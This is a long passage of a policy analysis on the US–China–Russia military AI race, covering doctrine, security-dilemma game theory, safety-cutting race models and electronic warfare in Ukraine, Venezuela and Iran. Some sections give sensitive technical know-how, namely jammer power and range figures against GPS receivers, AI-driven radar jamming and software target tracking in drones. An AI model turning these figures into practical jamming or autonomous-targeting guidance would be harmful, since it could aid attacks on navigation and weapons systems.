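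His method may overstate the pessimism. He found the articles by searching for AI together with words such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which probably favoured worried authors, and then selected those that discussed obstacles. Many of the authors would not have known about secret programmes. On the other hand, criticizing the PLA can damage a career in China, so the franker complaints may not have been published. The articles also predate the current generation of AI models. Better models would help with planning and image recognition, but they would not digitize paper logbooks or give the PLA combat experience. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still found PLA decision-makers beginning to recognize major difficulties and new weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

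### Russia: from Ogarkov to the jammer

Soviet officers thought about battle networks well before the PLA did, and Chinese strategists later read their work. In the second half of the 1970s, the Soviets coined the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" for the American combination of sensors, computers and long-range weapons. A single automated system would run the whole kill chain within minutes. They planned a smaller version, the reconnaissance-fire complex, for artillery at shorter range.

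Marshal Ogarkov wanted the Soviet Union to build these systems and knew why it would struggle. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled Ogarkov complaining in 1983 that American children played with computers while some offices in the Soviet defence ministry had none. The Kremlin removed him as chief of the General Staff in September 1984, a few months after his statement on guided weapons.

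Post-Soviet Russia was even poorer. After the Gulf and Kosovo wars, the military theorist Vladimir Slipchenko warned that precision strikes on a country's economy and command posts could now defeat it without it ever meeting an enemy soldier. Yet Vladimir Putin told parliament in May 2006 that the American military budget was about twenty-five times Russia's, and that Russia must not repeat the Soviet mistake of exhausting itself to keep up. Russia therefore needed a cheaper response than building an air force to match America's.

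Electronic warfare seemed to offer Russia good value for money against NATO's air power, which depends on radio at almost every step, from radar and data links to bombs that steer by GPS. A missile can be used only once, against a single aircraft or bomb, while a jammer can disrupt every receiver within range repeatedly. GPS signals come from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up, so even a fairly modest transmitter can drown them out. Russia also expected to fight on land near its own borders, where trucks could carry the jammers. When it reorganised its army after the 2008 war with Georgia, it gave the new combat brigades their own electronic warfare companies.

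Russia has a long tradition of jamming. Its electronic warfare troops celebrate 15 April, the date in 1904 when Russian operators at Port Arthur jammed the radio messages directing Japanese naval gunfire. But jamming has limits. A guided bomb that loses GPS can continue on its internal gyroscopes with less accuracy, jamming can interfere with friendly drones, and Work's adage about emitting and dying also applies to jammers.

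Russian officials give several justifications for military AI that do not depend on an American threat and that any ambitious military could use. In September 2017 Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and added that nobody should have a monopoly. In December 2022 he told the defence ministry's leadership that the most effective weapons worked fast and almost automatically, and he asked for AI at every level of decision-making. At the United Nations, Russian diplomats argue that autonomous weapons can be more accurate than people and so spare civilians.

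General Gerasimov presented Russia's case as defensive in March 2019. He accused the Pentagon of preparing a "Trojan horse" strategy that would stir up protest inside a country while precision weapons struck its most important sites. He called Russia's response "active defence".

### Who provoked whom

Beijing has repeated its version of the case with little change. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, blamed the arms race on "a certain country", plainly the United States, and said that China "never engages in any form of arms race". Baptista (2026) reported in *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* that in September 2026 China urged the United States to stop its military build-up in space after Washington acknowledged having weapons in orbit. The same week, the Chinese defence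 minister, Dong Jun, called for cooperation on AI and warned against a "zero-sum mindset", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead*.

Dates offer a partial check on these claims. Chuck Hagel, then the American defence secretary, announced the search for a third offset in November 2014.

| | Before November 2014 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| China | Guidelines for "high-tech" local wars (1993); writing on systems warfare (from the late 1990s); destruction of a satellite in a missile test (2007) | White paper that describes a worldwide trend towards "intelligent" and unmanned weapons (2015); Xi's call for intelligentization (2017); "intelligent military system" (2026) |
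| Russia | Reconnaissance-strike complex (late 1970s); electronic warfare companies in the new brigades (from about 2009); Gerasimov's remark about a fully robotic unit (2013) | Putin's remark about ruling the world (2017); national AI strategy (2019); Putin's demand for AI at every level of decision-making (2022) |

The plans to attack the American network clearly came before the Third Offset, which was in large part a response to them. They did respond to earlier American actions, namely the wars of 1991 and 1999 and, in the Soviet case, the weapons programmes of the 1970s. Beijing and Moscow are right to that extent. But the United States did not determine how they responded. Cozad and colleagues found that the PLA's ideas about systems grew largely out of its own Marxist-Leninist tradition of military science, despite some resemblance to American concepts.

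Intelligentization fits the official Chinese story better, since Xi made it policy only after the Third Offset was under way. But the shift had begun a little earlier. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*, the government was already writing about intelligent weapons in its 2015 white paper, two years before Xi's speech. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and in July 2017 China published a national plan to lead the world in AI. The PLA would very likely have wanted the technology even without Hagel's announcement.

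The Third Offset is an imperfect starting point for the American side too, because the Pentagon had already issued rules on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and evidently expected to build such weapons. Gerasimov made his remark about a robotic unit in 2013, before Work's programme began, so he was not reacting to it.

Chinese authors sometimes write about new technology as an opportunity rather than a response to a threat. In 1998 Senior Colonel Wang Baocun wrote in the PLA's newspaper that the revolution in information technology was "a chance of a lifetime", partly because such technology spreads quickly and is hard to keep secret. Liu's remark about overtaking on the bend is similarly optimistic. Qi (2026), of Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that China and the United States each fear falling behind and speed up when the other does. Qi also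 says, more candidly than either government, that neither country is merely defending the existing order, because both hope that AI will change it in their favour.

The two governments also use the word "defensive" in a way their opponents do not accept. In its 2019 white paper, China calls its policy defensive but refuses to renounce force against Taiwan or against outsiders who interfere. Missiles that keep American carriers away from Taiwan protect against intervention if the island is Chinese territory, but they enable an invasion if its people are entitled to go on governing themselves. Russia's position is weaker because in 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had not attacked it. Jamming may still be a sensible answer to NATO's bombs, but Russia has used it to support that invasion.

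## The case for restraint: racing makes all three less safe

Washington, Beijing and Moscow each describe their build-up as a response to a rival's. Advocates of restraint think all three may be partly sincere, and that this makes the competition dangerous. If each government arms because it fears the others, every success frightens a rival into building more, and all three can spend a great deal and end up in more danger than before. The competition would then be the main threat to all three, whoever is ahead.

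### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this process in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. Householders seldom have this problem, since bars on a window threaten nobody. But before 1914, the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also cut off Germany's trade and take its colonies, so Germany built a fleet of its own. Britain's objection that such a fleet could only be meant for use against Britain was partly correct.

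According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. That advantage depends on both cost and timing. If it costs more than a dollar to defend against each dollar spent on attack, both sides keep buying weapons. If striking first brings a large advantage, both sides have a reason to strike early in a crisis.

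Battle networks do badly on these tests. Software that recognises ships can help to sink an invasion fleet or to protect one. Missile defence does badly on cost, as Hasik complained. And a military that hopes to paralyse its opponent's network with an opening salvo, as the PLA does, has a strong reason to strike first. Defenders still have an advantage in holding ground, because landing an army on a defended island is very hard. But leaders act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence. In 1914 most European leaders thought that attackers had the advantage, so each wanted to move first, and they learned too late that trenches and machine guns favoured defenders.

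### Two games

Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be neither better nor worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

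The table shows a similar choice with the missing option added back. The first number in each box is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose American leaders think China will hold back with probability *p*. Their expected payoff is 4*p* if they hold back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if they race. Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. At fifty-fifty, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5. If both countries see the odds as fifty-fifty, they will race and get 2 each, even though both prefer mutual restraint, which would give them 4 each.

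Jervis calls this game the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Adding Russia makes restraint harder. If one country racing is enough to undo the benefits of restraint, and China and Russia decide independently, American leaders would have to think each of them about 82 per cent likely to hold back before choosing restraint themselves.

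Suppose that racing alone brings a decisive advantage and is worth 5 instead of 3. The expected value of racing is then 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* expected from restraint, whatever *p* is. Even a government certain that its rival would hold back would race. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both sides race and again end up with 2.

Reassurance and inspection can bring about cooperation in a Stag Hunt, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Repeating the game can help. If the other side responds to racing by racing in every later round, a state that races first gains one point once and loses two in each round after that. But the other side has to notice the racing, and AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

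The dispute is therefore partly about which game the states are playing. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, calls the military competition a prisoner's dilemma, but the motive he describes, each side's fear of falling victim to the other, would also be enough to prevent cooperation in a Stag Hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a "trust dilemma", which is another name for the Stag Hunt. They argue that a race could end in a great-power war, a loss of control over the AI or a dangerous concentration of power, so even the winner would regret it. Qi's remark that China and the United States both hope AI will change the existing order in their favour points the other way, towards a payoff of 5.

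A government may also not know which game its rival is playing. If its own payoffs are those of the Stag Hunt, but it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival's payoffs are those of the other game, it should race.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* makes an older objection, that both games are usually inadequate models of why states fail to cooperate. One clear weakness is that each game offers a single choice between two options, whereas a military makes hundreds of choices about AI. Racing alone might well be worth 5 for software that reads satellite pictures and much less than 3 for software that launches nuclear weapons. The three states are probably playing several games at once, and restraint has better prospects in some than in others.

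### Weapons that nobody can afford to slow down

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) applies this reasoning to autonomous weapons. A drone that waits for a distant operator's permission reacts more slowly than one that acts without it. Each side therefore has a reason to remove the operator, even if both would prefer to keep one. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, who admitted in March 2016 that the United States would have to decide how to compete if a rival delegated more to machines.

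They also expect such weapons to spread quickly. Autonomy is mostly software, which rivals can copy or steal, whereas a nuclear weapon requires ores, centrifuges and a state programme. The parts are also getting cheaper. For example, the price of laser sensors that detect objects all around a vehicle had recently fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Rivals would therefore imitate an early leader before its lead had made it much safer.

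One worst-case scenario is a crisis in which two swarms of autonomous weapons operate close together and one mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket. Cold War officers who received false warnings of nuclear attack had at least some minutes to check them, but a swarm might respond before anyone could check. When trading algorithms helped cause the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading, but no authority above the great powers can impose a similar safeguard on their swarms.

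Altmann and Sauer belonged to a committee that advocates robot arms control, and were predicting the behaviour of weapons not yet in service. They also mention that a malfunctioning swarm could destroy its own side's forces faster than anyone could stop it, which gives commanders a selfish reason to keep people involved.

### Cutting safety to win

Competitors can also save time by testing less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e*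 if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the one in *n* races it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the expected loss from this added risk equals the expected gain from winning more often, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that is above 1.

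The next table gives the resulting chance of disaster when *µ* is 1, with a second column for the case in which everybody knows everybody's capability.

| Rivals and enmity | Nobody knows the capabilities | Everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two rivals, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Three rivals, *e* = 1 | 67% | 75% |
| Three rivals, *e* = 0.5 | 33% | 53% |

Competitors skip more precautions when there is more enmity between them and, in most cases, when there are more of them. They also skip more when *µ* is small, because skill then matters little compared with the advantage gained by skipping precautions. Surprisingly, information about rivals also makes the race less safe, because a leader who can see a rival just behind has to skimp on precautions to stay in front. This weakens the hope that openness will calm a race.

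The model fits military AI only loosely. There is no single finishing line, and a bad target-recognition program would not normally be a disaster for the whole world. But Hegseth's readiness to accept "imperfect alignment" in order to move faster shows that the temptation to sacrifice safety for speed is real.

Fear of a shared disaster may not stop competitors from cutting corners on safety. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be. It would hit both sides whoever caused it, so it does not affect the choice between moving now and letting the other side move first. Caution by one competitor also achieves little. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that rush through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance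 of catastrophe. A common rule would stretch the stage to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly. The 75 per cent figure is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the finding that slowing down alone has little effect is more useful than the percentages.

People in a laboratory also respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised their own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The experimenters had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Players were more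 likely to make an unsafe move when their opponent had just made one, and those who had fallen behind also took more risks. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the experimenters looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and the participants were volunteers rather than military leaders.

### Who says there is a race?

If belief in a race can start one, it matters who spreads the belief. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that talk of a race to superintelligence has come mainly from Americans. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as people, while China was not obviously trying to get there first. Much of the lobbying came from technology companies. For example, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold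 Washington an AI race* reports that the head of the company Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", the day after attending his inauguration. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist Jack Snyder on how earlier groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats.

If this is right, governments could avoid the race by checking such claims before acting on them. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, warns that the us-versus-them story gives China a reason to join the race. Paul Scharre rejects the label "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), but he worries that militaries that believe they are in one will cut corners on testing.

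The argument is much stronger for superintelligence than for weapons. The PLA's own textbooks cover how to paralyse a battle network, and Xi has been calling for an intelligent military since 2017, so American lobbyists did not invent the military competition.

### The deterrence reply

Those who put deterrence first can accept the theory and still deny that it fits these rivals. A state that holds back alone gets a payoff of 0, which in practice could mean the conquest of Taiwan or an attack on a NATO member. Their favourite precedent, which Jervis himself describes, is British policy in the 1930s. The First World War had taught British leaders to fear needless conflict, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. This policy would have suited a Germany that was acting out of fear, but it helped Germany because Germany was in fact aggressive.

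The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, argues that Washington is losing sight of China's "revisionist intentions", its wish to overturn the existing order. It sees no basis for the Pentagon's hope for a peace that China could also accept. Russia's invasion of Ukraine makes it even harder to treat Moscow as merely nervous. Opponents of restraint argue that such governments would see it as weakness and that it would invite an attack.

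Promises do not solve this, because software is easy to hide and, as Jervis concedes, no government can bind its successors. Even the accidents of past races can support this point. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that germs escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories. The Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons.

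A clear lead may also be safer than a close contest. When two sides are nearly level, both can believe that they would win, and leaders who believe that are more willing to fight. Ustinov, who told his allies that the balance was against them, did not believe it. A country with a clear lead also has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the country in front could use part of its lead to work on safety. The safety-cutting model supports this argument. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so the risk of disaster is 80 per cent for a team that is 0.2 ahead and 20 per cent for one that is 0.8 ahead.

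Some favor developing AI even faster. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes an essay by Sarah Kreps on how speeding up could make the rivalry more stable, because the uncertain years before artificial general intelligence arrives may be the most dangerous. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, counters that unbridled competition invites disaster.

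### What the advocates of restraint answer

Most advocates of restraint want all sides to hold back together, usually on particular uses of AI and under some form of treaty. Few want the United States to do so alone, so the charge of appeasement doesn't apply to most of them. They still have to explain how anyone would detect cheating.

The best argument against counting on a clear lead is that nobody is likely to keep one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. That figure is for civilian models rather than weapons, but Work, too, thought a new military lead might last only five years. A lead also might not be clear. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that even experts disagree about what present systems can do, so both sides might think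 they were ahead.

A lead would also improve safety only if the leader used it to be more careful, but in 2026 the Pentagon believed it was ahead and chose to go faster. A rival that expected the United States to gain a decisive lead might attack before that happened. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war between nuclear powers is unlikely, but they do not rule it out, since the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

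Jervis suggests making it less harmful to be cheated, which both camps could support. If a state that holds back alone gets 1 instead of 0, because its network can survive a surprise attack, restraint in the Stag Hunt becomes the better choice once the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back, rather than 67. Hardened radios and protected software would do some of this while posing little threat to anyone, and they are the dull repairs that Work could not get the armed services to pay for. They would not be enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the lone racer gets 5 and racing would still score one point more than restraint at every level of trust.

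## Whether China and Russia have matched the United States in electronic warfare

The benefit of hardening radios depends on how well rivals can jam them. Electronic warfare is also the part of Robert Work's parity claim that outsiders can check best. Russia and Ukraine have been jamming each other's weapons since 2022, and in 2026 American aircraft flew against Russian-made air defences in Venezuela and Iran. China has not fought a war in this period, so the evidence about its capabilities is weaker.

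### How a small jammer drowns out a satellite

Engineers measure radio power in dBm, decibels relative to one milliwatt. Every increase of 10 decibels multiplies the power by ten, so an increase of 20 multiplies it by a hundred. A satellite-navigation signal reaches the ground at about −128.5 dBm, or roughly a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt.

A 10-watt jammer uses about as much power as an LED light bulb and transmits at 40 dBm. With nothing in the way, its signal loses about 130 decibels over 50 km and arrives at about −90 dBm. It is then about 38 decibels stronger than the satellite signal, or more than 6,000 times as powerful.

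A receiver can still work when jamming is stronger than the satellite's signal. Each satellite spreads its signal over a wide band using a code that the receiver knows, and matching what it receives against this code gains the receiver about 43 decibels for the civilian signal. It needs about 10 of those to read the signal reliably, so it can tolerate jamming about 33 decibels stronger than the signal, but not 38 decibels stronger.

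Designers can protect a weapon in several ways:

- **Encrypted signals.** The American military signal is spread about ten times more widely, which adds roughly 10 decibels. Encryption also protects against spoofing, in which the enemy transmits false satellite signals so that the weapon miscalculates its own position. It is very hard to forge a code one does not know.
- **Directional antennas.** A group of small antennas can cancel out whatever arrives from the jammer's direction, perhaps by 30 decibels. But a group of four can cancel only three directions, so an opponent can respond with more jammers. A shell also has little room for antennas.
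- **Inertial guidance.** Sensors measure every acceleration and turn, and a computer adds them up to estimate the weapon's position. Jamming cannot affect this, but small errors add up. A constant error of one-thousandth of the force of gravity puts a weapon half a metre off after ten seconds and about 18 metres off after a minute.

The table gives the distance within which a 10-watt jammer would defeat three kinds of receiver.

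| Receiver | Jamming it tolerates, relative to the signal | Range of the jammer |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian signal | 33 decibels | 90 km |
| Encrypted military signal | 43 decibels | 28 km |
| Encrypted signal and an antenna that cancels 30 decibels | 73 decibels | 0.9 km |

These are rough figures for a clear line of sight, and hills and the curve of the earth shorten them for a jammer on the ground. A truck can easily carry a jammer with a hundred times the power, which makes each range ten times longer. The same jammer can therefore be highly effective against one weapon and almost useless against another, so a report that "GPS weapons" failed is of little use unless it identifies the weapons.

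### Recognising an unfamiliar radar

Jamming a radar is harder than jamming GPS because the jammer must first identify the type of radar. A receiver on an aircraft measures the frequency, length, direction and arrival time of each pulse, and software sorts the pulses by transmitter. Older systems then look for a match in a library of known radars. A machine-learning system trained on many recordings can also give a reasonable estimate of the type of a radar that is not in the library. If the pulses speed up and the beam stays on the aircraft instead of sweeping past, the radar is probably guiding a missile.

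The system then has to choose a response, such as noise or false echoes at the wrong distance. It can try one and check whether the radar loses track and goes back to searching. If so, the software gives that response a higher score for next time. This trial and error is called reinforcement learning, and engineers do most of it in simulation because an aircraft under missile attack has little time to experiment. The scores can be misleading because a radar crew that recognizes a false echo may pretend to be fooled, and because militaries keep some radar settings secret until a war starts.

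In *Regaining EMS [electromagnetic spectrum] Superiority Through New Technologies* (2021), Bryan Clark, an analyst at the American think tank Hudson Institute, asked Congress to prioritize "cognitive" systems of this kind, along with faster AI-assisted reprogramming for equipment that cannot yet react in real time. He warned that AI has limited value in the wrong equipment, because a powerful search radar still reveals its position to anyone listening, even with AI software.

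There is very little public evidence of how well any of this works in combat. Army Technology, a trade publication, reported in March 2026 that the newest American and Israeli airborne jammers use AI to respond to threats by themselves, but it gave no example of a radar that the AI had defeated.

### American neglect after the Cold War

Clark's testimony makes the clearest case that the United States has fallen behind. He blames a change that the Pentagon started but did not finish. From the Second World War on, rival militaries relied on powerful radars and radios and tried to jam each other's. In the late Cold War, the Pentagon began to switch to stealth aircraft, sensors that only receive signals, and transmissions that are hard to detect. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it went back to upgrading its older equipment. It stopped after buying 21 B-2 stealth bombers and three stealth destroyers.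 Meanwhile, China and Russia developed their own stealthy equipment, as well as countermeasures against the systems the Americans had kept.

Clark identifies other American disadvantages that money alone would not remove. China and Russia would probably fight close to home, where they can send orders by cable and spread listening posts over ground they know well. American forces arriving from overseas depend much more on radio and radar. Clark also found that the Chinese and Russian militaries give electronic warfare equipment and specialists to units as small as a ground company, an aviation squadron or a single ship, while the Americans generally keep theirs at higher levels. When he testified, both rivals also had a more unified organisation for electronic warfare than the Pentagon, although the PLA later reorganised its information forces, in 2024.

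The PLA publicly displayed the J-16D, a jamming version of a two-seat fighter, in 2021, and has a carrier-based counterpart, the J-15D. American officials said in 2018 that China had also installed jammers on its artificial islands in the South China Sea. According to Clark, China can draw on a strong commercial electronics industry to keep producing new countermeasures, whereas Russia mostly adapts older systems gradually.

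Clark told Congress that "multiple assessments" put the American military behind its adversaries, and that it had less than a decade to regain an advantage over China. His evidence for the neglect is strong, because anyone can check how many bombers the Air Force bought. But the number of companies with jammers is weak evidence of how well the jammers work. He was also recommending technologies that his own institute had studied, and he credited the United States with new training methods and better doctrine for coordinating its jammers, sensors and radios. His testimony explains well how the rivals could have caught up, but only evidence from a war could show that one of them has.

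### Guided shells in Ukraine

The best evidence concerns the American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by GPS and normally lands within about four metres of its target. In a March 2024 statement to Congress, quoted in Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute said that Excalibur hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their jamming.

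Other accounts give a lower starting rate and a longer decline. Kyiv Post cites a *New York Times* report on Ukrainian data for nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The rate started at 55 per cent in January and then fell. According to a *Washington Post* report reprinted by the Sun Journal, the rate dropped below 10 per cent over several months, and Ukraine stopped using the shell in 2023.

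The decline appears to be real. Three thousand shells is a large sample. Ukraine had a reason to stress the failures while it was asking the Pentagon for upgrades, but an army short of ammunition would be unlikely to abandon a shell that worked. The exact percentages are less reliable. The Ukrainian assessments are confidential, and all three accounts probably rely on them, so the accounts do not really confirm each other.

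The Japan Times (2024) reported that the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb, a glide bomb launched by a rocket, had also lost much of its accuracy. Defence Blog's *US-made weapons in Ukraine struggle against Russian jamming* reports that jamming affected the HIMARS launcher's guided rockets too, but it gives a success rate only for Excalibur.

These reports support much of what Work said about Russian electronic warfare. Russia found a way to defeat American precision weapons within months, using ground-based jammers close to its own border. The main reservation is that Russia was fighting Ukraine rather than the United States. Ukraine had existing versions of the weapons and a small air force to hunt the jammers. American forces would have attacked the jammers with far more aircraft and might have brought weapons better protected against jamming.

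### How jamming drives autonomy

Neither Russia nor Ukraine could hold such an advantage for long. Patt told Congress that a new weapon has about two weeks at its best before countermeasures appear. The clearest example is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into a target by watching video from its camera. It needs one radio link for the pilot's commands and another for the video, and a jammer can attack either.

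Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* found that Russian jamming of the command link had not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones. The drones hop between frequencies in a predictable pattern that a skilled opponent could imitate, but the Russians seemed much better at flooding a wide band with noise than at this kind of deception. The video link remained a weak point for both sides. This is an eyewitness account from one side, so it is better evidence of how the jamming worked than of how often each kind of failure occurred.

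Russian drones were also vulnerable to jamming. In 2022 and 2023, most Russian FPV drones used radio and most of the heavier attack drones navigated by satellite, and small Ukrainian companies sold jammers that could stop both. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* describes how Russia responded with fibre-optic drones. These unwind a thin glass cable as they fly, which carries commands and video and cannot be jammed. According to the article, the turning point came in spring 2025, when the elite Rubicon unit used such drones against Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. Russia later added mesh radios, which can route a signal around jamming by passing it from one drone to another. Russia imports much of the hardware for both technologies from China.

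Ukraine has since adapted again. Re: Russia, an analysis site, reports that Ukraine has regained the upper hand in the drone war with drones that are much less vulnerable to Russian jamming, and that Ukrainian drones now threaten Russian troops and supplies up to 50 or 60 km behind the front. Russia has also put jammers on some of its long-range Shahed attack drones to disrupt interceptor drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* cites an American analyst who thinks the early results look mixed. Both armies depend on propaganda and foreign support, so claims about who is ahead in a given month deserve some caution, but the pattern of measure and countermeasure appears in every account.

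The other way to deal with a broken link is to make the drone depend on it less. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the video still works. Software on the drone then keeps that part of the picture in the centre and steers towards it. Such tracking matters most in the final few hundred metres, because defenders tend to put jammers near what they want to protect. Similar software can replace satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

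A drone that only follows a target its pilot has marked is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. But if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, the drone is useless unless its software can find one. A drone with that ability is an autonomous weapon, and adding it may require only a software update. Jamming therefore gives armies a practical reason to leave more decisions to software, even if no general wants machines to choose whom to kill.

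Fibre-optic cable keeps a drone's pilot in full control despite radio jamming, and without it the Russian and Ukrainian armies would probably have moved towards autonomy faster. But the cable is heavy, can snag or break, and reaches only some tens of kilometres. That range is often enough in eastern Ukraine, whereas Taiwan is about 130 km from the Chinese mainland at the nearest point. The cables of a drone swarm would also soon tangle. In a war over Taiwan, the choice would more often be between a radio that survives jamming and a drone that can work without one.

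### American electronic attack in Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, American forces flew into Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro. General Caine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that more than 150 aircraft took part (Breaking Defense, *150 aircraft, cyber effects and 'overwhelming force'*, 2026). They included EA-18G Growlers, the navy's jamming aircraft. Space Command and Cyber Command disrupted the Venezuelan defences before the strikes began. Gunfire or a missile hit one aircraft, but all of them returned.

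The Growlers had a physical advantage over the radars they jammed. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to an aircraft, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, whereas jamming travels only one way. Doubling the distance therefore makes the echo 16 times weaker but the jamming only 4 times weaker. A radar crew can try to compensate by transmitting with more power. According to the analyst Callum Kaye, quoted in Army Technology's *Why did Venezuela's air defence fail in US Caracas raid* (2026), Venezuelan crews did so and gave away their positions to American missiles that home in on radar.

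Venezuela had Russian equipment, including long-range S-300 missiles and shorter-range Buks, and a Chinese JY-27A radar, which is supposed to detect stealth aircraft. *Eight Military Takeaways from the Maduro Raid*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, says that the poor performance of these defences in the raid must worry Moscow and reflects badly on the radar.

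However, it is doubtful that the defences were working at all. *Russian Air Defenses in Venezuela Failed During U.S. Operation* (The Moscow Times, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report in which American officials said the S-300s and Buks were not connected to radar. Photographs and satellite images showed that key parts were in storage. Venezuela had run short of spare parts and Russian specialists, and some launchers may not have worked for years. This is hard to reconcile with Kaye's account of crews turning up their radars' power. Both accounts could be true if they describe different radars, but the *Times* report draws on images as well as officials' statements, while Kaye seems to be inferring what happened from the equipment involved.

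Outsiders also cannot separate the effects of jamming from everything else in the raid. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says only that the Growlers were "potentially" used against Venezuelan radars. A cyber operation may have cut the power, and agents on the ground had reportedly planted jammers beforehand. The raid proves that the United States can combine all these methods far from home, but it provides almost no evidence of how well American jamming works against Russian missiles.

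### American electronic attack in Iran

Iran at first appeared to be a harder test. The American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. Two days later Caine said that Cyber Command and Space Command had moved first, "blinding Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond", according to the Department of War transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. More than 100 aircraft followed, some for electronic attack, and American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first day. After 57 hours Caine claimed local air superiority.

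The Americans clearly used electronic warfare. *New Details On How Space Force Has Waged Electronic Warfare Against Iran* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September that the Space Force had taken part. How much it contributed is less clear, since Caine gave no technical details and neither side has published measurements. Some of the credit belongs to Israel. *The electronic warfare personnel who 'opened' the skies of Iran* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that Israel is giving its Defense Prize to the command whose electronic warfare personnel "opened" the Iranian skies.

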